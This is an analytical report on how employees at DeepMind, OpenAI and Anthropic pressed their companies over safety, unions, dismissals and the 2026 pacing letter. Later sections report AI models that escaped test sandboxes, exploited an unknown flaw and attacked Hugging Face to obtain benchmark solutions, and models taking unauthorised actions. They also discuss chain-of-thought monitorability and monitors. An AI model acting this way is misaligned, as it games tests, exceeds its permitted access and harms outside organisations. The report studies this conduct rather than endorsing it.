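DeepMind's London staff began organising a union after Google dropped its weapons pledge, and the Pentagon deal gave them a further reason. They want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. An anonymous developer told The National that hundreds of colleagues had signed earlier petitions and received "non-answers" at staff meetings. If Google ignored the union too, the developer said, members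 would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

In the spring of 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union. Some headlines described this as a vote by DeepMind's workers to unionise. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", and the whole staff had not been balloted. This matters because union members are very likely to want their union recognised. A union needs only 10 per cent of the relevant employees as members to begin the legal process. In an office of 1,200, that is 120 people, and 98 per cent of them would be fewer than a tenth of the staff. The union's membership at DeepMind may be much larger, but the 98 per cent figure doesn't show its size.

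Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily on 19 May and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). If such talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent public body that can order an employer to recognise it. The CWU and its partner, Unite, had applied to the CAC once over Google UK before the DeepMind vote, according to the committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025).

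#### What the law lets a union bargain over

Even if the unions win before the Committee, Google might still be free to sign any military contracts it likes. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer that the Committee orders to recognise a union need only negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to cover more. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on exactly those three subjects. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management now argues that employees may not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. None of the campaign's four main demands concerns pay, hours or holidays.

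Voluntary agreements can go much further. The British law firm Lewis Silkin's guide *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) explains that they may cover the allocation of work or duties, which could include a right to refuse certain projects. Most collective agreements bind the two sides "in honour only", so a union can't enforce them in court. But some of their terms can become part of each employee's contract, and the employee can then sue if the company breaks them. Google would find it much harder to withdraw a right of refusal secured this way than a pledge on a website.

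The right to refuse would protect the employee who used it, but it would restrict Google only if nobody else took over the work. The ethics body that staff are asking for could have a wider effect, but only if it could stop a contract and Google could not abolish it.

Union recognition could still help indirectly. Members would have an organisation that Google could not dissolve by closing a mailing list, and that could organise a strike over pay or working conditions. British law protects strikes over employment matters, including the allocation of work, but would give weaker protection to a walkout purely against Israeli or American policy. Organisers therefore have reason to frame their demand around the work employees must do rather than Google's customers.

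New legislation has made it easier for unions to reach employees by giving them a right of access to workplaces from 30 October 2026. Google has since agreed to let another union, Prospect, meet its British staff. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* notes that the agreement doesn't cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected. In ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, Google says it made the agreement to comply with the law, so its employees had not needed to persuade it.

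#### Before the ballot

The campaign may already have won one concession. Liguori resigned in October 2026 and published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which bars them for life from disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now intends to amend existing contracts because of Liguori's public campaign. The change would make it safer for former employees to criticise the company, at little commercial cost. Liguori came to think petitions were not enough, and told an interviewer that staff should have gone on strike that year.

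As of 1 December 2026, the ballot at DeepMind had not yet taken place. According to Steinhorn, the union will win if more people vote for it than against it, and its organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will take part. A recent vote elsewhere in Britain shows that an active union can still lose. In November, staff at the games company Rockstar rejected recognition by 75.3 per cent to 24.7 per cent, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. Rockstar had just released one of the most successful games in history, and its dispute was not about military work, so the result does not predict how DeepMind staff will vote. But it showed how many Rockstar employees had never supported the campaign, which a vote among union members could not have shown.

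## Threats to resign, departures and dismissals at AI developers

Organisers at DeepMind have talked about a research strike but have not called one. OpenAI's employees went further in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless their chief executive was reinstated. He was back within five days. Employees who have since asked OpenAI for more caution have had support from far fewer colleagues and much less success.

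### The revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the commercial company, dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no direct say in its governance, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. About 95 per cent of the staff, more than 700 people, signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

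In terms of the earlier bargaining example, OpenAI stood to lose an enormous amount if its employees left in November 2023, and would forgo almost no profit by giving in. Press reports at the time described a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Most of that value depended on people who could have been working at Microsoft within weeks. The directors gave up their own authority when Altman was reinstated, but OpenAI lost no product, customer or investor.

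The revolt shows that employees of an AI developer can overturn a board decision when they act together and have other jobs to go to. It is poor evidence of what they could achieve against the company's commercial interests, because the staff and the largest investor wanted the same thing.

Employees had a financial reason to side with Altman, because his dismissal put at risk the share sale that would have let them cash in their equity. Many also had reason to be loyal to him, having built the company under him, and the board told them little about why it had acted. It is also awkward not to sign a letter that almost all of one's colleagues have signed. Since 95 per cent signed, the signatories must have included recent recruits with few shares to sell, which suggests that money was not the only motive.

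People could also be seriously worried about safety and still want the board to go. Jan Leike appears not to have signed the letter, but he too called on the directors to resign. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. Sutskever reportedly helped to remove Altman and then supported his return.

The result lasted. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he was still running the company in late 2026. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Keeping Altman has not required the company to give up revenue each year, and the executives who returned to power had strong reasons to uphold the decision. The staff used their power to defeat a non-profit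 board that could overrule commercial interests, which is relevant to anyone who hopes that employees will restrain AI companies.

### A fifth of the computing power

Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised their team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Without enough computing power, a team can describe a danger in a large model but can't test many remedies. Leike said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had voiced his disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time before he resigned.

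This promise conflicted with OpenAI's commercial interests, because a company cannot use the same chips for safety research and for training its next product. But the commitment was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI had fixed the amount of computing power in 2023. Once the company had ten times as much computing power as it did then, the whole allocation would equal only 2 per cent of its capacity, even if the team used it all at once.

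OpenAI closed the Superalignment team days after Leike's departure and moved its work into other research groups. In August 2024 Altman said that 20 per cent of the company's computing resources would go to safety, according to a summary on the financial site CapEdge. Taken literally, this is larger than the original promise, because it covers all of the company's computing resources. It is also harder to check, because OpenAI can decide what counts as safety, which might include routine product testing or a filter that blocks offensive answers. The original promise was to a specific team, whose head could say publicly that it had not received its share.

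Leike soon joined Anthropic. His resignation embarrassed OpenAI and may have helped Anthropic, but it did not secure the computing power his team at OpenAI was supposed to have.

### What departing staff could say

Leike spoke out while OpenAI's exit agreements still discouraged departing staff from doing so. The agreements required them to promise never to disparage the company and forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars for long-serving employees. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI penalised combining exit with voice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

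Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, the same week Leike resigned. Altman said that OpenAI had never cancelled anybody's vested equity, and the company withdrew the terms. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by doing so, since the change delayed none of its models. Yet it had kept the clauses until a journalist published them, so a company can leave even an easy demand unmet for years if nobody outside hears of it.

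The order of events supports the view that exposure caused the change, because Altman had already announced that the clauses were gone when two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to him in August about whistleblower protections. Former employees share the credit with the press, since some of them took a financial risk to make the terms known. The change also seems to have lasted. Several people criticised OpenAI publicly within days of leaving in October 2026, which they could hardly have done under the old terms without risking their equity.

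In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and do not use vested equity to punish critics.
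2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, so that current and former employees may raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories wanted to make it easier for later employees to object to any model or danger. OpenAI had largely granted the first request before the letter appeared. In 2026 its spokesperson pointed to internal channels for reporting safety problems, but these fall short of the second request because the reports go to the company that may be at fault.

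Requests three and four would cost little directly, but they would weaken a company's control over its secrets. If an employee is allowed to decide that a danger justifies revealing how a model works, competitors may find out too. A promise not to retaliate is also hard for outsiders to enforce, because a company can give another reason for firing someone.

### Warnings in 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within about a week of one another in February 2026, warning of risks. Eight days after that report, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The company had probably been rewriting the policy for much longer, so the researchers may have left too late to affect it. But if Anthropic feared that dropping the commitment just after such departures would look worse, that fear did not delay the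 decision.

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols as a result. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

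These emails are close to a direct test of whether a safety objection can outweigh a launch date. The employees took a specific fault to people who could fix it, and those people refused, giving a commercial reason. The warning also proved well founded. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at the end of October, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. A replay makes any monitor look better because its designers know what happened, and these may not be the safeguards the two employees had in mind. Even so, the result suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI time to intervene.

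After the attack, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company takes security concerns seriously and has slowed some of its development. OpenAI did not delay a test in response to two emails, but it changed its monitoring and halted some of its training because of a public accident.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his complaint that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take enough care. Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Doing so would slow every launch, and would therefore cost far more than a single delay.

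OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. That reply does not show that Robinson's departure changed its plans. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra earlier the same week, before his resignation became public.

### Two accounts of three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety or alignment, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

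The three had been trying to preserve monitorability, which is people's ability to follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Many current models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A design that does more of the reasoning internally may perform better but leaves fewer steps to check. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. The Wall Street Journal reports that Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack and argued internally that METR might not get enough access.

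The demand on monitorability could have been very expensive for OpenAI. If a less readable design produced a better model, the company would have had to give up that advantage and hope that its rivals did the same. METR's inquiry threatened another commercial interest, OpenAI's intellectual property, which Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing.

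On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research who was helping METR, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking confidential information.

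OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they forgive mistakes made in good faith. They did not describe the violations, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

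The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for pressing safety concerns or for working closely with outside experts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing his proposal and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she could open because of earlier recruiting work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had asked OpenAI to remove her access and that, when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

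OpenAI's account is supported by the fact that it had let the three argue their case for months, had put Korbak on the METR inquiry and had acted only after a leak. But it gave them no written explanation, and its reason for dismissing Wang is unclear, which both favour the employees' account. Wang says she was told that she lost her job because of her access to the email account, but OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that this access was not itself a problem.

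Both sides may also be sincere. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI was developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. A company worried about a leak could have treated informal contact with outsiders as a serious breach, while the employees saw it as part of their work. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In that case, the researchers could have lost their jobs because of commercial secrecy, without any executive wanting to silence them.

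How OpenAI treated other employees would help decide between the accounts. The Journal reports that investigators also questioned other people. Retaliation would be more likely if some of them had contacted outsiders in the same way, had never campaigned for safety, and kept their jobs. If OpenAI has dismissed people for similar conduct who had no record of raising safety concerns, that would support its account. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI what the three shared and whether it has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

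The dismissals may discourage other employees, whatever OpenAI intended. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. If an employee with $10 million in unvested shares sees a 5 per cent risk of being dismissed for speaking to an outside assessor, her expected loss from doing so is $500,000. A clear rule about what employees may tell assessors would remove much of that risk.

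After they left, the three asked OpenAI to embed outside assessors, preserve monitorability and set clear rules for working with safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised before the dismissals. In its statement, OpenAI called for an industry-wide commitment on monitorability that would include OpenAI, but it did not promise to avoid less readable designs if rivals used them. It also did not offer new rules on contact with outsiders, which was probably the easiest of the three requests to meet.

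### Do companies concede only what is cheap?

One hypothesis about these cases is that AI companies agree to demands that burden them little and resist those that slow development. To test it fairly, we have to judge how much a demand would burden the company before we look at its response. Otherwise any demand that succeeds will look minor afterwards. A reasonable measure is how long the demand would delay launches and how much computing power or control over valuable secrets the company would give up.

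By that measure, most of the cases at OpenAI fit the pattern. The company withdrew its exit terms, a change that did not affect its models, and reinstated a chief executive whom its main investor also wanted. It refused extra monitoring that might have delayed a release, and it never gave the Superalignment team as much computing power as Leike thought it needed. It has accepted some outside assessment, which is a larger concession than changing an exit agreement but need not stop a launch.

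However, companies have not always agreed to demands they could easily meet. The exit terms stayed in place until the press exposed them, and in October OpenAI did not promise clear rules for talking to outside researchers. Demands that are easy to meet also tend to be easier to explain and check. Anyone can understand that a company shouldn't threaten to take back shares its employees have earned, but few people can judge whether a test has enough monitoring. Some successes may therefore be due to publicity rather than, as hypothesized, to how easily the company could meet the demand.

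OpenAI has also accepted expensive delays. It halted some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but only after its models had attacked other organisations and failed internal tests. In these cases, OpenAI resisted employees' requests for expensive precautions before an accident and became more willing to accept them afterwards. Employees can still matter after an accident, because executives need somebody to tell them what to fix. No reported case shows whether the two employees' earlier emails influenced the safeguards OpenAI later adopted.

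Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. It supports the hypothesis for that company's public disputes but cannot show how often AI companies quietly accept a delay.

### Who is left to object

Departures could also weaken later resistance by removing people who would have objected. Transformer names four employees who appear not to have signed the letter supporting Altman in November 2023: Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe. All four had left by mid-May 2024. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal.

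The non-signers Transformer named had all left, but this is weak evidence of a purge of dissenters because Transformer was writing about people who had left. About 5 per cent of the staff, or nearly 40 people, did not sign, and most of them may have stayed. A list that OpenAI published in December 2023 is better evidence because it existed before the departures. Excluding administrative and communications staff, it named ten contributors to a grant programme for superalignment research. By mid-May 2024, only three of them remained at the company.

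Even a modest difference in how long people stay can greatly reduce the number of objectors. Suppose that 10 per cent of a company's recruits would object to a dangerous launch, that 30 per cent of such people leave each year, and that only 10 per cent of everyone else does. If the company keeps a constant size, the share of objectors, *x*, settles where as many leave as arrive:

0.3*x* = 0.1 × [0.3*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)]

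This gives *x* ≈ 0.036, so objectors would make up less than 4 per cent of the staff even though one recruit in ten was willing to object. The figures are illustrative, and a fast-growing company would have a higher share of objectors because more of its staff would be recent recruits.

The departures of 2024 didn't end dissent within OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni joined in 2025 or later, and Wang returned in 2025 after leading a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. About a year later, they were pressing the company's leaders on monitorability and outside access. They had less experience of the company and weaker relationships with its leaders than the people who left in 2024. Whether others replace Korbak, Balesni and Wang depends partly on how safety researchers interpret the dismissals when considering a job at OpenAI.

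People who leave may also keep working on the problem elsewhere. Leike took his research to a competitor, and Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit and kept criticising OpenAI. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's contact, contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Many others leave quietly because they expect to do better research somewhere else, so the company loses an objector and the public doesn't learn why they left.

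The table compares the cases in which employees asked for something specific. It leaves out the February resignations and Robinson's departure because neither was about a single decision.

| Demand | Likely cost to the company | Response | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate Altman (2023) | Little commercial cost; the directors lost their authority | OpenAI's board gave way within five days | Altman still chief executive in late 2026 |
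| Provide the promised computing power (2024) | Fewer chips for training and products | OpenAI closed the team, then made a broader pledge | Hard for outsiders to check |
| Withdraw the exit terms (2024) | Almost none | OpenAI withdrew them after press exposure | Apparently still gone in late 2026 |
| Grant a "right to warn" (2024) | Less control over secrets | OpenAI had largely met the first of four requests | Protection from retaliation disputed since the 2026 dismissals |
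| Monitor tests more closely (2026) | Possible launch delay | Executives refused; OpenAI added monitoring after the attack | Too early to judge |
| Embed assessors, keep reasoning readable, clarify the rules (2026) | Outside access; possibly a more capable design | OpenAI agreed in principle and signed four assessors | Too early to judge |

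## The 2026 employee letter on the pace of AI, and what the companies did next

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies signed a single request about the pace of AI development. Over the next four months, OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a model, Anthropic delayed a model, and both companies let in outside evaluators. This looks like the biggest success employees have had, although the signatories did not ask their employers for anything, some of them ran those companies, and several of the later decisions followed accidents.

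Four explanations compete for each decision, and each predicts something different about the record.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Employee pressure | Staff asked for the decision beforehand, managers hesitated or resisted, and the company did roughly what staff wanted |
| Incidents | The decision came soon after an accident, dealt with the fault, and lapsed once the company had fixed it |
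| Fear of regulation | The decision followed a bill, a lawsuit or a political promise, and went about as far as officials required |
| Leaders' own views or commercial aims | Leaders had argued for it before anyone pressed them, or it cost little and helped them to hire, raise money or shape the rules |

More than one explanation can be true of the same decision. The employee explanation requires that staff demanded the change before the company made it. An email in which an executive gives way to that demand would come close to proving the explanation, but such emails rarely become public, so not finding one is only weak evidence against it. If there were a 50 per cent chance that staff pressure decided a particular pause, and a 30 per cent chance that outsiders would learn of it if it had, finding nothing would lower the first chance only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41 per cent.

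### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its written commitment to pause, which left employees who wanted a pause with no written promise to hold the company to. Employee pressure is unlikely to have been the reason, because researchers were leaving AI companies with public warnings that same month. The judgement of Anthropic's leaders and the company's commercial position are more likely explanations.

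By September Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. His long-held fears don't by themselves explain why he hadn't done so in February, when Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone. The two positions are closer than they look, since a company can be unwilling to stop alone and still want everyone to slow down together. Events between February and September must explain the rest of the change.

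### What the signatories asked for

The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any employer to delay a model or pause training.

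The letter asked for preparations to coordinate later, a point much of the press missed. Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Mowshowitz stressed the request for preparation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and strongly supported it. He also thought the letter was skilfully drafted, because it used the word "pacing" rather than "pause" and did not spell out the full danger, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad things were.

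The signatories disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Wording that sceptics can sign attracts more names, but it also contains very few demands that an employer could refuse.

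OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed. Neither company gave anything up by agreeing, so the endorsements are poor evidence that employees had changed either company's position.

### Who signed, and who organised it

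One version of the website lists 1,171 names. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after publication, and the total had passed 1,300 by September. He also quotes a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
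| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many of the signatories were senior. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with four of the company's other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Since Amodei signed the letter himself, it can hardly count as pressure on him from his employees. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, later wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a campaign that relies on worried junior staff to convince complacent bosses is based on a mistaken view of Anthropic.

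Amodei had already asked for more than the signatories did. In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, a rare documented case of outside groups helping employees of several frontier developers act together. It isn't known whether the nonprofits changed anyone's mind or mainly gave people who already agreed a text and a place to sign it. Mowshowitz's impression is that the effort concentrated on prominent staff.

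The letter may have had its largest effect on the employees themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their worry. An engineer who has seen 546 colleagues' names has less reason to think she would be objecting alone. Nobody has measured whether this made staff more outspoken in September.

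### The break-in and the August pauses

OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in the week before the letter came out. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's account, as relayed by The Decoder, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, then targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the benchmark's solutions. The incident could therefore have both led people to sign the letter and caused the pauses that followed, which would make the letter look like the cause of the pauses even though it wasn't.

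*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its own models.

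Nolan writes that the two companies paused "partly in response" to mounting concern among researchers, which also produced the July letter. That is the most direct published claim that employees influenced the pauses. But Nolan does not describe a demand that led to either pause, and the companies said they paused to investigate what had gone wrong. The two companies whose models had broken out also had the largest shares of signatories, so comparing them with the other companies cannot show whether the breakouts or employee pressure led to the pauses. Better evidence comes from before the accident, when OpenAI refused its own employees' request for closer monitoring.

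The pause did not delay OpenAI for long. The company told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after Heath's article, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable release. If the incident explains the pause, OpenAI should have resumed because it had fixed the fault. But in September another of its research models got onto the internet, so either the repairs were incomplete or OpenAI had put its schedule ahead of finishing them.

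### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on Monday 7 September, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of irresponsibility. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than keep their heads down. The post had drawn more than 115 million views when Axios spoke to him two days later. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his equity would vest. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected the race to push it into cutting corners.

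Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* quotes an Anthropic employee who told colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Six people told Isaac and Conger that AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Altman said at a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

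On Saturday 12 September, five days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments.
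3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The timing gives some support to the view that employees moved their leaders, who acted within days of a staff demand. The Wall Street Journal also places the leaders' endorsement of "pacing" after Coxon's resignation. But Amodei had signed a letter about pacing in July, and Altman had said on the day it came out that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Pachocki had called for voluntary slowing and binding rules on 6 September, the day before Coxon resigned. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic inside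 OpenAI "in recent weeks". The quote doesn't show whether staff or executives had raised it.

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective that could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable. If he had yielded to his staff, he might not have said so. But both reasons date from after February, so they could explain why he changed his mind when he did, which his general beliefs cannot. He also linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' website, so the employees supplied at least the language of his proposal.

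Staff did not get the pause they had urged. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and only the first of his steps bound Anthropic even if others did nothing. Two people told Isaac and Conger that the companies also feared breaking competition law if they agreed to slow down together.

Fear of new federal limits doesn't explain much either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown after the essay appeared. Amodei was also asking for stricter rules. Still, a company may want rules it helped write, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill.

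The commercial explanation is harder to dismiss. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and Alberto notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up commercial advantage. If every company slowed down equally, those already ahead would stay ahead.

Of these explanations, the leaders' existing views best explain what the essay says, and the summer's events best explain why it appeared in the autumn. Coxon may have influenced the exact week. He may also have influenced readers more than he influenced the author, since by 12 September millions of people had already heard the warning from someone with no Anthropic shares to promote.

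### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun such work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

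| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Employees should share information, except on subjects such as model architecture | Pre-approved employees; assessors must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
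| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and The Wall Street Journal reported Anthropic's terms. Reuters adds that METR also cannot see customer data or legally privileged documents, and that Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

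The programme at OpenAI is narrower than Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", though Apollo may explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project lasting only six weeks. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

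The restrictions on conversation affect employees as well as assessors. An evaluator who can publish gives a worried engineer somebody to tell besides her managers, which is close to what the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter requested. She is less likely to use that channel if the company must approve her first. Mowshowitz explains that Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

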